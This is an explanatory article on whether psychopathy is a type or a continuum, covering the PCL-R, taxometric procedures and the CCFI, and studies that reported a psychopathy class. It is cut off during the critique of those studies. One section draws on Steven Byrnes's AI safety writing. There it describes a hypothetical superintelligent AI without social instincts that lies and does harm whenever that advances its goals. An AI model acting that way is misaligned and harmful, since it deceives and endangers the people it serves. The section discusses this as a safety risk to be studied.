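# Is Psychopathy a Type or a Continuum, and Would a Flawed Copy of Human Social Instincts Fail by Degrees?

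## What it means to call psychopathy a type or a continuum

Psychopathy is a pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation, impulsiveness and antisocial conduct. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether psychopaths differ in kind from everybody else or just have much more of something that everybody has a little of. On the second view, "psychopath" refers to the high end of a scale, much as "tall" does. The answer matters to clinicians and to courts, which use psychopathy ratings in decisions about offenders. It also bears on a proposal in AI safety to give a future AI something like the instincts that make people care about one another. The first copy of those instincts will probably be inexact, so it would help to know how a flawed copy behaves.

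### From a clinical description to a score out of 40

The modern concept of psychopathy goes back to Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist who set out 16 criteria for it in 1941. They include superficial charm, lack of guilt, dishonesty, egocentricity, poverty of emotion and failure to learn from punishment (Lilienfeld, 1994, *Conceptual Problems in the Assessment of Psychopathy*). Cleckley thought that many psychopaths had no history of antisocial behaviour, and that some of them did well in politics or entertainment. He never addressed whether psychopaths were a distinct class of people or had ordinary traits to an extreme degree, as Guay, Ruscio and colleagues (2007) note in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy*.

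Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist, turned the description into a measure. Researchers now mostly use its revised form, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained rater interviews the person, reads the institution's files and scores each of 20 items 0 if the feature is absent, 1 if it is present to some degree, and 2 if it is clearly present, for a total between 0 and 40. Eighteen of the items fall into four groups called facets, and the facets fall into two broader factors. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of psychopathy and moral decisions, gives the grouping as follows.

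| Facet | Items | Broader factor |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation and deceit | Factor 1: core personality traits |
| Affective | lack of remorse and guilt, shallow affect, lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility | Factor 1: core personality traits |
| Lifestyle | proneness to boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, parasitic lifestyle, lack of realistic long-term goals | Factor 2: social deviance |
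| Antisocial | poor behavioural control, early conduct problems, juvenile delinquency, revocation of conditional release, criminal versatility | Factor 2: social deviance |

The other two items count only towards the total. Raters agree fairly well on these scores. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* reports excellent agreement when a second person independently scored about one interview in ten.

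The affective facet overlaps heavily with what researchers who study children and adolescents call callous-unemotional traits, meaning a lack of guilt, empathy and emotional depth. A ten-year-old can have these traits without any of the criminal history that fills the lower half of the table. They are the part of psychopathy that matters most for the comparison with AI, because they concern how much other people's feelings matter to someone, while items such as parole violations have no obvious equivalent in a machine.

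Researchers conventionally count a person who scores 30 or more on the PCL-R as a psychopath. Hare meant the total to express how closely somebody resembles a prototypical psychopath, and he proposed 30 as close enough. He also accepted that there were good arguments for using the score as a quantity, with no cutoff. Other researchers use different cutoffs. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* gives a range from 25, for ratings from files alone, to 30, for files plus an interview. *Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors Are Related to Character Maturity*, a study of young Swedish offenders, mentions a proposal to use 25 in Europe. Some of this variation reflects the rating method, since ratings from files come out slightly low for high scorers and a lower cutoff may well identify the same people. Still, any cutoff is a decision about how much resemblance is enough, and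 that decision can be useful whether or not there is a natural boundary near it.

A person's score on the checklist depends heavily on which items it includes. Someone who fits Cleckley's description but has never been in trouble, and who scores 0 on all five antisocial items, loses 10 points. This person can score at most 30, and only with the maximum on each of the other 15 items. Lilienfeld raised the same difficulty about an earlier version of the checklist, asking whether someone with all the personality traits and almost none of the deviant lifestyle is a psychopath. Cleckley would presumably have said yes. The number of people who qualify also depends on the definition. Lilienfeld cites work by Hare in which 39% of criminals met the American diagnostic criteria of the time for antisocial personality disorder, which rest mainly on a record of bad behaviour, while only 28 to 30% of inmates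 qualified as psychopaths.

### What lies behind the scores

The dispute over whether psychopathy is a type or a continuum concerns the hidden variable that produces people's scores, which nobody observes directly, rather than the scores themselves. In the same way, a teacher who marks papers in algebra, geometry and mental arithmetic sees three sets of marks and infers a mathematical ability behind them. The *latent structure* of a hidden variable is its form, meaning whether people fall into classes or vary along a range.

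A *taxon* is a class that exists whether or not anyone has defined it. Pregnancy is an example. Symptoms such as nausea and tiredness vary in degree and also occur in people who are not pregnant, but a person is either pregnant or not. The *complement* is everyone in the sample who does not belong to the taxon, such as all the patients in a doctor's waiting room who are not pregnant. They may have nothing else in common. A *dimension*, such as height, is a quantity that people have in different amounts, with no natural boundary anywhere along it. A basketball coach may find it useful to consider only players who are at least 190 centimetres tall, but that cutoff does not divide people into two natural classes.

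A graph of the scores can't reliably show whether psychopathy is a class or a dimension, because the scores can form a single hump even when there is a distinct class, and two humps even when there is only a dimension.

Scores can form a single hump even when they come from two distinct classes of people. Adding together two bell curves of the same size and width produces a dip between them only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average). If one group is much smaller than the other, as psychopaths would be, the gap has to be wider still. Two humps can also appear when there are no distinct classes. A researcher who tests 300 prisoners and 300 schoolteachers for antisocial conduct will probably find a hump for each group, because the study didn't recruit the people who would score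 in between.

Lopsided scores are just as ambiguous. Most people have never had a conditional release revoked, so nearly everyone scores 0 on an item like that, and the few who score higher look like a small separate group. Guay and colleagues point out that a continuous trait with rare symptoms can produce the same pattern as a small taxon, even in the specialised graphs researchers use to tell the two apart.

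They also warn about a subtler mistake, which can arise when a researcher calculates each person's probability of belonging to the supposed class instead of plotting raw scores. These probabilities often cluster near 0 and 1 with few people between, but this can happen even when the scores form an unbroken range, so it isn't necessarily evidence for two kinds of people. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no items and everybody starts at even odds of membership. Each "yes" doubles the odds and each "no" halves them. Someone with 12 yeses and 8 noes ends up at 16 to 1 in favour, or 94%. Someone with 8 yeses and 12 noes ends up at 16 to 1 against, or 6%. Both people scored near the middle of the range, but their probabilities are near opposite ends. More items make the effect stronger.

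Lilienfeld, who wrote before most of the relevant studies existed, found no good evidence even for two humps in psychopathy scores. He thought the common practice of splitting people into "psychopaths" and "controls" at a cut score was hard to justify. If psychopathy is a dimension, the split discards the differences among people within each group and reduces statistical power, and he suspected that it caused some of the field's null results. Splitting people is right if psychopathy is a taxon, but the cut score should come from a procedure that identifies who belongs to the class.

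Paul Meehl, the American psychologist who developed the main statistical tests for this question, argued that a type suggests one decisive cause that a person either has or lacks, such as a dominant gene, while a continuum suggests many small causes that add up.

Guay and colleagues list a good deal of evidence that psychopathic offenders differ from other people in the amygdala, which helps people react to threat and to fear in others, and in the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps them change course when an action stops paying off. They judge that these findings make a taxon worth looking for but do not establish that one exists. An average difference between the two groups would appear if every psychopath had a distinct fault, but it would also appear if amygdala responses varied gradually across the whole population and the researchers had compared the two ends.

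### From human callousness to a flawed copy

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that can learn and do roughly everything people can. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind that would learn and think on principles similar to the human brain's. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts he began in 2022, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examined how people could use such a system safely. In his account, programmers write a reward function that determines what the system finds good or bad, and the system's motives develop from that function and its experience.

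Byrnes uses high-functioning sociopaths to show that human-like intelligence can exist without compassion. ("Sociopath" is an older term that clinicians now seldom use, but in everyday speech it means much the same as "psychopath".) These people have human brains and can hold down jobs, make long plans and read others well enough to manipulate them, yet compassion and friendship seem to have little influence on them. An engineer could therefore build human-like intelligence without compassion. Byrnes argues that this would also be easier than building both, since compassion needs extra machinery that nobody yet knows how to program.

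Byrnes makes the strongest version of this case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), published in February 2026. He argues that a system that achieves difficult things by searching for whatever actions bring about its goals will lie and do harm whenever that helps, unless its motives prevent it. He thinks people have such motives because evolution gave them social instincts, innate drives that make other people's feelings and opinions matter to them. He does not extend the prediction to today's language models, because he thinks they owe most of their abilities to imitating humans, and most humans are not ruthless.

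How much the existence of sociopaths proves depends partly on whether psychopathy is a type or a continuum. Byrnes grants that high-functioning sociopaths have some social instincts, though very different ones from other people's. In *Social drives 2* he guesses that they feel the reward most people get from others' approval very weakly or not at all, and it matters which. If psychopaths form a class with some component missing, a sociopath is a working example of a mind without that component. If they are at the far end of a continuum, a sociopath shows only that intelligence can survive with very little compassion. That it could survive with none is then an extrapolation, though it seems a fairly safe one.

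An obvious response to the danger is to build the missing instincts into the AI. Byrnes calls the result a "social-instinct AGI" in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*. Researchers would work out the circuits behind human social and moral feeling, remove what they did not want (he mentions rage and lust for power) and install the rest. He doubts that they would make a perfect and complete copy, and suggests it is more realistic to hope they come to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour.

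**If human callousness is graded, with no gap between psychopaths and everyone else, it may seem to follow that a flawed copy of human social instincts would fail by degrees.** Ordinary people already differ in how much they care about others, and small differences in their makeup produce small differences in conduct. By the same reasoning, an AI whose social instincts were slightly off would be slightly more callous than a typical person, and a worse copy would be more callous again, with no sudden jump. Developers could then hope to notice a mild failure and correct it before a severe one. If psychopaths were instead a taxon with one decisive cause, the same reasoning would suggest that a single omission might produce a different kind of agent, with no milder version to give warning.

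Graded callousness in humans isn't enough to show that machines would also fail by degrees. Byrnes separates an easy argument for trusting a social-instinct AGI from a hard one. The easy argument is that the AGI falls within the human range in every respect, so whatever holds for humans holds for it. The hard one requires knowing exactly how innate drives and life experience combine to form moral intuitions, and he says nobody has written the textbook on that. Reasoning from graded callousness to graded machine failure is an argument of the easy kind, but Byrnes doesn't expect an AGI to fall entirely within the human range. It is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and its instincts may lack parts that every human has, including psychopaths. Studies of prisoners and schoolchildren can show how people vary when genes and upbringing adjust a complete set of human circuits,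 but they may not include anyone who lacks a circuit that an engineer leaves out.

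## How taxometric tests tell a type from a continuum

The spread of people's scores can't show whether psychopaths are a class, so the taxometric method examines how several measurements of the same people relate to one another. Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed this family of procedures from the 1960s onwards. According to *Taxometric Analysis* (Ruscio and Wang, 2022), Meehl wanted to find out whether people prone to schizophrenia form a distinct class. Researchers have since used the method to study many other subjects, including depression, attachment in infants and flashbulb memories.

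Every procedure starts from a set of *indicators*, measured variables that should reflect the hidden one. For psychopathy, these might be scores on the four facets of the PCL-R. The researcher then compares two models. In one, the sample is a mixture of a taxon and its complement, and people may also vary within each group. In the other, people differ only along one or more dimensions. Both models imply that the indicators correlate in the sample as a whole, since callous people tend to be manipulative in either case. The models differ in the results they predict when the researcher divides the sample and examines each part separately.

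### MAMBAC

MAMBAC, short for "mean above minus below a cut", uses two indicators, such as scores for callousness and impulsivity. The researcher ranks everyone by callousness, makes a cut near the low end, and subtracts the average impulsivity of the people below the cut from the average impulsivity of the people above it. The researcher then repeats the calculation at successively higher cuts, up to the high end, and plots the differences as a curve. Ruscio, Carney and colleagues (2017), in *Using the Comparison Curve Fix Index (CCFI) in Taxometric Analyses*, made 50 evenly spaced cuts and kept at least 25 people beyond the first and the last, because an average over a few people is unstable.

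If there is a taxon, the curve peaks where the cut best separates the two groups. Suppose 25 of 100 people belong to the taxon, and all 25 score higher on callousness than everyone else. Members average 2 on impulsivity and the others average 0. A cut between the groups gives a difference of 2. A cut halfway along the line puts 25 members and 25 others above it, so the average above is 1 and the difference falls to 1. A cut that leaves ten people above it puts 15 members among the 90 below, which raises the average below to 0.33 and reduces the difference to 1.67. Real indicators don't rank people this perfectly, so the peak is lower and rounder.

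A dimension gives a bowl-shaped curve. If both scores follow bell curves and correlate at .5, a cut at the average gives a difference of 0.80 standard deviations, while a cut two standard deviations above or below the average gives 1.21. The ends are higher because a cut there separates a few extreme people from almost everyone else.

### MAXCOV and MAXEIG

MAXCOV, short for "maximum covariance", uses three indicators. The researcher sorts people by the first, divides them into slices (tenths of the sample, for instance) and calculates the covariance of the other two within each slice. Covariance measures how far two variables rise and fall together. To calculate it, the researcher takes the difference between each person's score and the slice's average on both variables, multiplies the two differences, and averages the products across the slice.

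Ruscio (2015), in *Taxometrics*, illustrates the procedure with a class that everyone already accepts. In a sample of equal numbers of men and women, measured for height, voice pitch and sensitivity to non-verbal cues, women on average score higher on the last two, but within each sex the two are unrelated. The shortest tenth of the sample is nearly all women and the tallest tenth nearly all men, so pitch and sensitivity have almost no covariance in either group. Around average height the sexes mix, and this alone produces an association, because the people with higher voices are mostly women and so tend to be more sensitive as well.

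The covariance between the two remaining indicators depends on how evenly a slice mixes taxon and complement members. Let P be the share of people in the slice who belong to the taxon. If the complement's average is set to 0 on both indicators, the taxon's average is d1 on one and d2 on the other, measured in standard deviations within a class. We assume the indicators are uncorrelated within each class, so the covariance in the slice comes only from the difference between the class averages.

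1. The slice as a whole averages P × d1 on one indicator and P × d2 on the other.
2. Taxon members are on average (1−P) × d1 above the slice's average on one indicator and (1−P) × d2 above it on the other. The product is (1−P)² × d1 × d2, and it counts with weight P, their share of the slice.
3. Everyone else is on average P × d1 below on one and P × d2 below on the other. Two negatives multiply to a positive, P² × d1 × d2, and this counts with weight 1−P.
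4. Adding the two parts gives P(1−P)² + (1−P)P², which simplifies to P(1−P). The covariance in the slice is therefore P(1−P) × d1 × d2.

If both differences are 2, the covariance is .1 × .9 × 4, or 0.36, in a slice where one person in ten belongs to the taxon. It peaks at 1.0 when half the people in the slice belong, and falls back to 0.36 when nine in ten do.

A dimension also produces some covariance within a slice. People with similar scores on the sorting indicator still differ in the underlying trait, because no indicator measures it perfectly, and these differences make the other two indicators vary together. But if scores have a bell-shaped distribution, the trait varies by the same amount in every slice, so the curve is flat. The table compares a sample of two equally large classes, two standard deviations apart on every indicator, with a sample that has one dimension and no classes.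 The indicators have the same spread and correlate at .5 overall in both samples, so the full-sample correlations can't show which sample contains classes.

| Score on the sorting indicator | Share of taxon members, if there are two classes | Covariance with two classes | Covariance with one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0 (complement's average) | 12% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
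| 2 (taxon's average) | 88% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.50 |

The peak moves if the classes differ in size. Ruscio notes that in a sample with 10% men and 90% women, people of middling height are still nearly all women, and the most even mix may not come until the ninth or tenth slice. If a taxon makes up 10% of the sample and the classes are again two standard deviations apart, the even mix falls among the top 6% of scorers. A researcher who divides the sample into tenths will then see the curve rise into the last slice without coming back down, a shape taxometricians call a cusp. Psychopaths would be a minority in nearly any sample, so a psychopathy taxon should produce roughly this shape.

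MAXEIG ("maximum eigenvalue") extends MAXCOV to more than two output indicators. The researcher takes a table of the covariances among the output indicators, replaces each indicator's own variance with zero, and calculates the table's largest eigenvalue, a single number for how strongly the indicators vary together. With two output indicators, the eigenvalue is the size of their covariance. With three that covary equally, it is twice their shared covariance, so the curve is taller but has the same shape. Researchers usually run MAXEIG on overlapping slices, called windows, each sharing 90% of its people with the next.

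MAXCOV and MAXEIG are so similar that agreement between them is no extra evidence. When Ruscio and colleagues compared their results across 100,000 simulated samples, they correlated at .999. Meehl's method relies on *consistency testing*, which means drawing a conclusion only when procedures that work in different ways agree, so a study needs more than these two procedures to meet that standard.

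### L-Mode

L-Mode, short for "latent mode", combines at least three indicators into one score for each person. It does this with factor analysis, a standard technique for finding what a set of measurements has in common. The researcher then plots how many people have each score. Two humps in the plot suggest two classes, and one suggests a dimension.

Combining indicators makes real classes easier to see than any single indicator does. Suppose two equally large classes are 1.25 standard deviations apart on each of four indicators, which is less than the 2 needed to produce a dip between them. If the indicators are uncorrelated within classes, their sum separates the classes by 5 points (four times 1.25) and has a standard deviation of 2 within each class (the square root of four). The combined separation is therefore 2.5 standard deviations, enough for a dip. If the indicators correlate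 at .30 within classes, the combined separation falls to 1.8 standard deviations and the dip disappears, even though the two classes still exist.

### Why a skewed scale can look like a small class

Telling a type from a continuum is harder when scores are skewed, as they usually are for rare and serious conduct. A cusp in a MAXCOV graph can come from a small taxon, but it can also come from a continuous trait measured with skewed indicators. Ruscio explains that the range of scores on the output indicators widens as scores on the sorting indicator rise. In the low slices, nearly everyone scores at or near the bottom on both output indicators, so the two can't covary much. They can covary more in the high slices, where scores are more spread out.

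A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Take two yes-or-no items about serious misconduct, and suppose a person's chance of a "yes" is the same on both. In a low slice, half the people have a 1% chance and half have a 3% chance. In a high slice, half have a 20% chance and half have a 60% chance. The more antisocial half is three times as likely to say yes in both slices, but the covariance between the items is 400 times as large in the high slice (0.04) as in the low one (0.0001). The curve rises sharply at the right-hand end, much as it would for a small class of psychopaths, even though the example contains no such class. A skewed dimension can also make a MAMBAC curve rise to the right, as Guay and colleagues note.

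Researchers can't fix this by insisting on symmetrical indicators, because a small taxon would itself skew the scores. Adding a few high-scoring psychopaths to a large group of other people gives the combined scores a long upper tail, even if the scores in each group follow a bell curve.

### Simulated data as the standard of comparison

For a long time researchers judged their curves by eye, comparing them with model curves that Meehl and his colleague Leslie Yonce had published in the 1990s. The model curves came from 700 artificial data sets in which scores followed a bell curve and the two classes were equally variable. Few real samples meet those conditions, and a researcher who hoped to find a taxon could usually see a peak somewhere.

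A flat curve was also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the trait was continuous or only that the indicators were too poor to reveal a class. Ruscio compares this with significance testing, where failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't establish that it is true. By that logic, a taxometric study could support a taxon but hardly ever a dimension.

In 2007 Ruscio and two colleagues introduced a way around both problems. The researcher replaces the general-purpose model curve with two artificial data sets that match the real sample in its size, its number of indicators, the skew of each indicator and the correlations among them. One set has a purely dimensional structure. To make the other, the researcher provisionally sorts the people in the real sample into a taxon and a complement, imitates each group separately, and merges the results. Guay and colleagues, for instance,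 put everyone with a PCL-R score of 30 or more into the supposed taxon. The software that most researchers now use creates an artificial population of 100,000 for each structure, draws 100 samples from each, and runs every sample through the same procedures as the real data.

Using simulated data accounts for skew because the dimensional data are as skewed as the real data. If skew alone can produce a cusp, the dimensional comparison curve will have one too, and the researcher can see whether the real curve climbs more steeply. Sometimes the two comparison curves are nearly the same, in which case the data can't distinguish the models and the researcher should draw no conclusion. If the comparison curves differ and the real curve follows the dimensional one, the study has found positive evidence for a dimension, which the older method could not provide.

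### The comparison curve fit index

The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) puts a number on which simulated curve the real one resembles more. At each point on the graph one takes the vertical distance between the real curve and the dimensional curve, squares it, averages the squares over all the points, and takes the square root. This root-mean-square distance is FitDim. The same calculation with the class curve gives FitTax. Despite the names, a smaller number means a better fit. The index is then:

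CCFI = FitDim / (FitDim + FitTax)

The CCFI runs from 0, a perfect match with the dimensional curve, to 1, a perfect match with the class curve. At .50, the real curve is equally far from both. If the real curve lies .02 from the dimensional curve and .06 from the class curve, the CCFI is .02 / (.02 + .06), or .25, which favours a dimension. Swapping the distances gives .75, which favours a taxon.

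The index measures only relative fit. Distances of .2 and .6 also give .25, although the real curve is then ten times as far from both simulations. A low CCFI therefore shows that the dimensional model fit better than the class model, but the dimensional model may still describe the data poorly. A researcher has to look at the graphs to judge that.

Each procedure gives its own CCFI, and researchers normally average them. MAMBAC and MAXEIG also give several curves each, since the indicators can switch roles. Four indicators allow 12 MAMBAC curves, one for each ordered pair. Ruscio and colleagues compared averaging the curves and then calculating one CCFI with calculating a CCFI for each curve and averaging those. For MAMBAC with every possible pair, averaging the curves first correctly identified the structure of 94.4% of simulated samples, compared with 83.0% for averaging the CCFIs. This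 is probably because single curves are noisy, and averaging cancels more of the noise when it is done before the CCFI is calculated.

A CCFI near .50 doesn't reliably distinguish a type from a continuum. In the same paper, the average of the three procedures' CCFIs had a typical standard error of about .044, so a study that obtained .47 could easily have obtained .51 with a different sample from the same population. By convention, researchers treat anything from .45 to .55 as ambiguous. Some prefer .40 to .60, which produces fewer mistakes but leaves more studies without an answer. Ruscio and colleagues tried setting the ambiguous range separately for each study, based on its estimated standard error, and found that this worked no better than a fixed range and sometimes worse.

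### Trying every size of class

To simulate the class model, a researcher has to decide how large the taxon is. For adult offenders, researchers can use a cutoff such as 30 on the PCL-R, but many traits have no such cutoff, and a bad guess might make the class model look worse than it is. To avoid guessing, the researcher can compute a CCFI profile by simulating 39 class populations, in which the taxon makes up 2.5% of people, then 5%, and so on up to 97.5%, and calculating a CCFI with each. If there is a taxon, the CCFI should be highest near its true size. In an early demonstration that Ruscio and colleagues describe, the profile peaked at .687 for a taxon of 40%, close to the sample's true figure of 41.6%.

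The profile also distinguishes types from continua somewhat more accurately. The best version, a weighted average of the 39 values that gives more weight to those near the estimated size of the taxon, classified 98.2% of simulated samples correctly. Choosing one of the 39 sizes at random still gave 97.0% when the researchers averaged the three procedures, so a wrong guess about the size of the class apparently reduces accuracy only slightly. This matters for psychopathy because a critic could otherwise dismiss any dimensional result by arguing that the researchers had put the boundary in the wrong place.

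Where an established diagnostic rule exists, Ruscio and colleagues recommend using it instead of the profile, because a rule can pick out the particular people who ought to belong to the class, whereas the profile fills the class with the highest scorers.

### What the data must be like

None of the procedures can find a class if the indicators barely separate its members from everyone else. Ruscio and Wang give the following requirements, which come from Meehl's rules of thumb and later simulations.

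| Requirement | Threshold | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the sample | at least 300 people | each cut or slice must leave enough people to average |
| Size of the supposed taxon | at least 50 people and 10% of the sample | otherwise no slice may contain an even mix |
| Number of indicators | at least 2 (3 for MAXEIG and L-Mode) | the procedures use relations between indicators |
| Possible values of each indicator | at least 4 | coarse scales produce many ties |
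| Separation of the classes on each indicator | d of at least 1.25 | weak indicators give low peaks |
| Correlation of indicators within a class | no more than .30 | it produces covariance where there is no mixing |

The separation, d, is the difference between the class averages in standard deviations, as in the MAXCOV derivation. The formula there gives a peak covariance of 1.0 when d is 2 for both indicators, but only 0.39 when d is 1.25 for both. Correlation within classes also makes the peak harder to see, because it adds covariance to slices that contain only one class.

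A single PCL-R item has too few possible values to use as an indicator, because it can only be scored 0, 1 or 2. Adding up the items in a facet solves this, since a four-item facet runs from 0 to 8. If people still tie on the sorting indicator, the software repeats the calculation at least ten times, randomly reordering them each time, and averages the results.

Much of this research takes place in prisons, largely because of the rule about the size of the taxon. If one adult in a hundred were a psychopath, a random sample of 5,000 adults would contain the necessary 50, but they would make up only 1% of the sample instead of the required 10%. Among the offenders whom Guay and colleagues studied, 19% scored 30 or more.

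Researchers check how well the indicators separate two classes before they know whether the classes exist. They divide people provisionally, with a diagnostic rule or a cutoff, and measure how far apart the two groups are on the indicators. Passing this check is not evidence for a taxon, because splitting a continuum at a high score also produces groups that differ a lot on the indicators that make up the score. The check shows only that the test had a fair chance of finding a class at that boundary.

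Published studies don't always meet these requirements. Kliem, Krieg and colleagues (2021), in *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, applied the CCFI profile to a survey of 3,878 ninth graders. Their provisional class was the 313 pupils who gave the most callous answer to at least two of four key questions. That is enough people, but only 8.1% of the sample. The paper reports that most separations exceeded 1.25, but in its table the average separation for the full sample is between 1.16 and 1.24, depending on the indicators used. The average is higher for girls (1.31 to 1.37) and lower for boys (1.03 to 1.12).

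These shortfalls are small, and Ruscio and Wang say that strength on one requirement can make up for a borderline value on another. The sample of nearly 4,000 may well do that here. Simulations by Ruscio and colleagues are also somewhat reassuring. They halved the separation on two indicators in each sample, which took both well below 1.25, and the CCFI still correctly identified 94.9% of the samples that had classes. But each sample also had at least three sound indicators, so the result doesn't quite cover a study whose average indicator falls short.

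### How often the tests are right

Nobody can check a taxometric result on psychopathy against the truth, so researchers estimate the method's accuracy using artificial data whose structure they chose. In the largest test, *Comparing the relative fit of categorical and dimensional latent variable models* (2010), Ruscio, Walters and colleagues generated 100,000 samples, half with two classes and half with a dimension. For each sample, they averaged the CCFIs from MAMBAC, MAXCOV and L-Mode, then classified it as a taxon if the average was above .50 and as a dimension if it was below. This was correct for 98.0% of the samples. When they excluded the 5.2% of samples with averages between .45 and .55, accuracy on the rest was 99.4%.

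A single cut at .50 made about 2,000 mistakes. The ambiguous band reduced them to about 570 but left about 5,200 samples unclassified, most of which the single cut classified correctly. In *Dimensions over categories*, a meta-analysis of taxometric research, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues cite the 99.4% accuracy without mentioning the samples left out. For a method that has to give an answer every time, 98.0% is the fairer number. Averaging the procedures helps, since MAXCOV alone was right for only 92.3% of the same samples.

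These percentages apply to data of the kind that the researchers simulated. Ruscio and colleagues, who reused the 100,000 samples in 2017, describe the usual recipe for such data:

- between 300 and 1,000 people, with three to eight indicators
- a taxon of 10% to 50% of the sample
- classes 1.25 to 2 standard deviations apart on each indicator
- correlations of up to .30 within classes
- anything from no skew to heavy skew, and one class up to four times as variable as the other

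The recipe makes classification difficult in some respects, particularly skew, but it keeps taxon size and class separation within the recommended limits. A class that made up 2% of a community sample would be outside those limits. Ruscio and Wang say that comparison data make it possible to detect classes of very unequal size, so a taxon that small may still be detectable. However, the 99.4% shouldn't be quoted as the chance of finding one.

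Published results suggest that the change of method made a large difference. Haslam and colleagues collected 502 findings on many traits and disorders. Of the findings from studies that used the CCFI, 16.7% favoured a taxon, compared with 57.8% from studies that did not. After controlling for research topic, studies with the CCFI were 4.88 times as likely to find a dimension. Haslam and colleagues infer that many of the older taxa were spurious. The index may not explain the whole difference, because studies that use it also tend to have larger samples and finer-grained indicators.

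The CCFI can identify classes as well as continua. The simulations found no strong bias towards continua, and several independent studies using the index on real data have found classes for problem gambling, autism and alcohol use disorder, among others.

The simulations leave out the decisions a researcher makes before the analysis. Every artificial sample was drawn at random from a population that fitted one of the two models, but a real trait may fit neither, and a real sample may not be random. If a researcher recruits only prisoners and schoolteachers, the CCFI may correctly indicate two groups in the sample even if the population isn't divided into groups.

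## Studies that reported a distinct class of psychopaths

Between 1994 and 2005, psychologists published four taxometric studies that reported a distinct class of psychopathic or persistently antisocial people. Three of the four came from one group of Canadian researchers, and none used simulated comparison data.

### The evidence for a class

Harris, Rice and Quinsey (1994), in *Psychopathy as a Taxon*, studied 653 serious offenders assessed or treated at a maximum-security institution. They ran taxometric tests on scores from the Psychopathy Checklist and on variables covering antisocial behaviour in childhood, adult crime and reoffending. The checklist scores indicated a distinct class, and the data on childhood behaviour problems supported it. Adult criminal history varied continuously and could not reveal the class by itself.

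This pattern makes sense if some people form a class that is antisocial from an early age. Childhood problems would then identify its members fairly well, whereas an adult record also depends on opportunity, the police and how long a man has already been locked up. The tests also didn't find a class in everything, since the result for adult crime was continuous. But the childhood variables weren't fully independent evidence, because two of the five items in the checklist's antisocial facet, early conduct problems and juvenile delinquency, cover much the same behaviour.

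Guay and colleagues point out that the class appeared only in the Factor 2 items, which cover impulsive and antisocial conduct. The Factor 1 items, including lack of empathy and lack of remorse, gave no evidence of a distinct class. So even if Harris, Rice and Quinsey were right, they had found a class of persistently antisocial men. Callousness, the trait that matters most for the comparison with AI, might still vary by degree.

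If the class begins in childhood, researchers should be able to find it in children. Skilling, Quinsey and Craig (2001), in *Evidence of a Taxon Underlying Serious Antisocial Behavior in Boys*, looked for it among 1,111 schoolboys from one large urban area. Their three sets of items resembled the diagnostic criteria for conduct disorder, the youth version of the Psychopathy Checklist, and a scale built from eight items that had identified the class in 1994. They found a distinct class of boys who had already done seriously antisocial things. The researchers acknowledged that only a study that followed the boys into adulthood could show whether their antisocial behavior persisted.

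The following year, *Identifying Persistently Antisocial Offenders Using the Hare Psychopathy Checklist* (Skilling, Harris and colleagues, 2002) reported a class in a different measure, the criteria for antisocial personality disorder. The sample was 684 male offenders, many of them from the 1994 sample. Scores on these criteria correlated strongly with PCL-R scores in this sample and in a separate one of 74 offenders, and the two measures predicted violence about equally well. The researchers concluded that the same natural class underlay both measures. Like the 1994 result, this suggests a class defined by conduct.

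Their colleague Lalumiere (2006) made the boldest version of the claim in *The Crocodile's Tears*, writing that people either are psychopaths or are not, with no degrees of psychopathy. On this view, a PCL-R score measures the probability that someone belongs to the class. A man who scores 28 is more likely to be a psychopath than a man who scores 20, but he is no more psychopathic. Lalumiere noted that researchers had found a distinct class among psychiatric patients, prisoners and schoolboys, and that psychological measures rarely show such a division. However, the 1994 and 2002 samples overlap, so the adult evidence is weaker than this list suggests.

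Vasey, Kotov and colleagues (2005), in *The latent structure of psychopathy in youth*, accepted that there was a class but doubted that it was psychopathy. They thought it was too broad, and closer to what criminologists call life-course-persistent antisocial behaviour, which starts early and continues through life. They also suspected that an ordinary school sample contained too few psychopaths for the tests to detect, so they added clinical cases. They reported two classes, a broad antisocial one and a much rarer one whose size fitted psychopathy.

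The evidence for the rarer class came from a parent and youth questionnaire on 386 children and adolescents. The class made up an estimated 8% of the sample using MAXEIG and 4% using L-Mode, or about 31 and 15 people. Both estimates are below the usual minimum of 50 people and 10% of the sample. Vasey and colleagues made clear in their abstract that they believed they had found two classes, but later papers describe the result inconsistently, and at least one lists it among the studies that support a continuum.

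### Problems with the ratings and the statistics

Most of the published criticism comes from Guay and colleagues and from *Is antisocial personality disorder continuous or categorical?* (Marcus, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2006). The table shows which of their main objections these critics raise against each study.

| Study | Ratings from files alone | Items reduced to yes or no | Untested or unreliable statistics | Different groups combined |
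|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, Rice and Quinsey (1994) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Skilling and colleagues (2001) | – | yes | yes | – |
| Skilling and colleagues (2002) | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Vasey and colleagues (2005) | – | – | – | yes |

The raters in the 1994 study worked from institutional files and did not interview anyone. Such files tend to contain plenty about what a man did and little about whether he felt remorse. When the evidence for an item is missing, a rater may fill the gap from related items, and Guay and colleagues warn that this can produce a *pseudo-taxon*, an apparent class created by sampling or measurement. Suppose one file describes a brutal assault in detail and another describes a string of thefts briefly. A rater who decides that the first man is a psychopath might give him 2 on each of five poorly documented items and give the second man 0 on each, a 10-point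 difference based on almost no evidence about those items.

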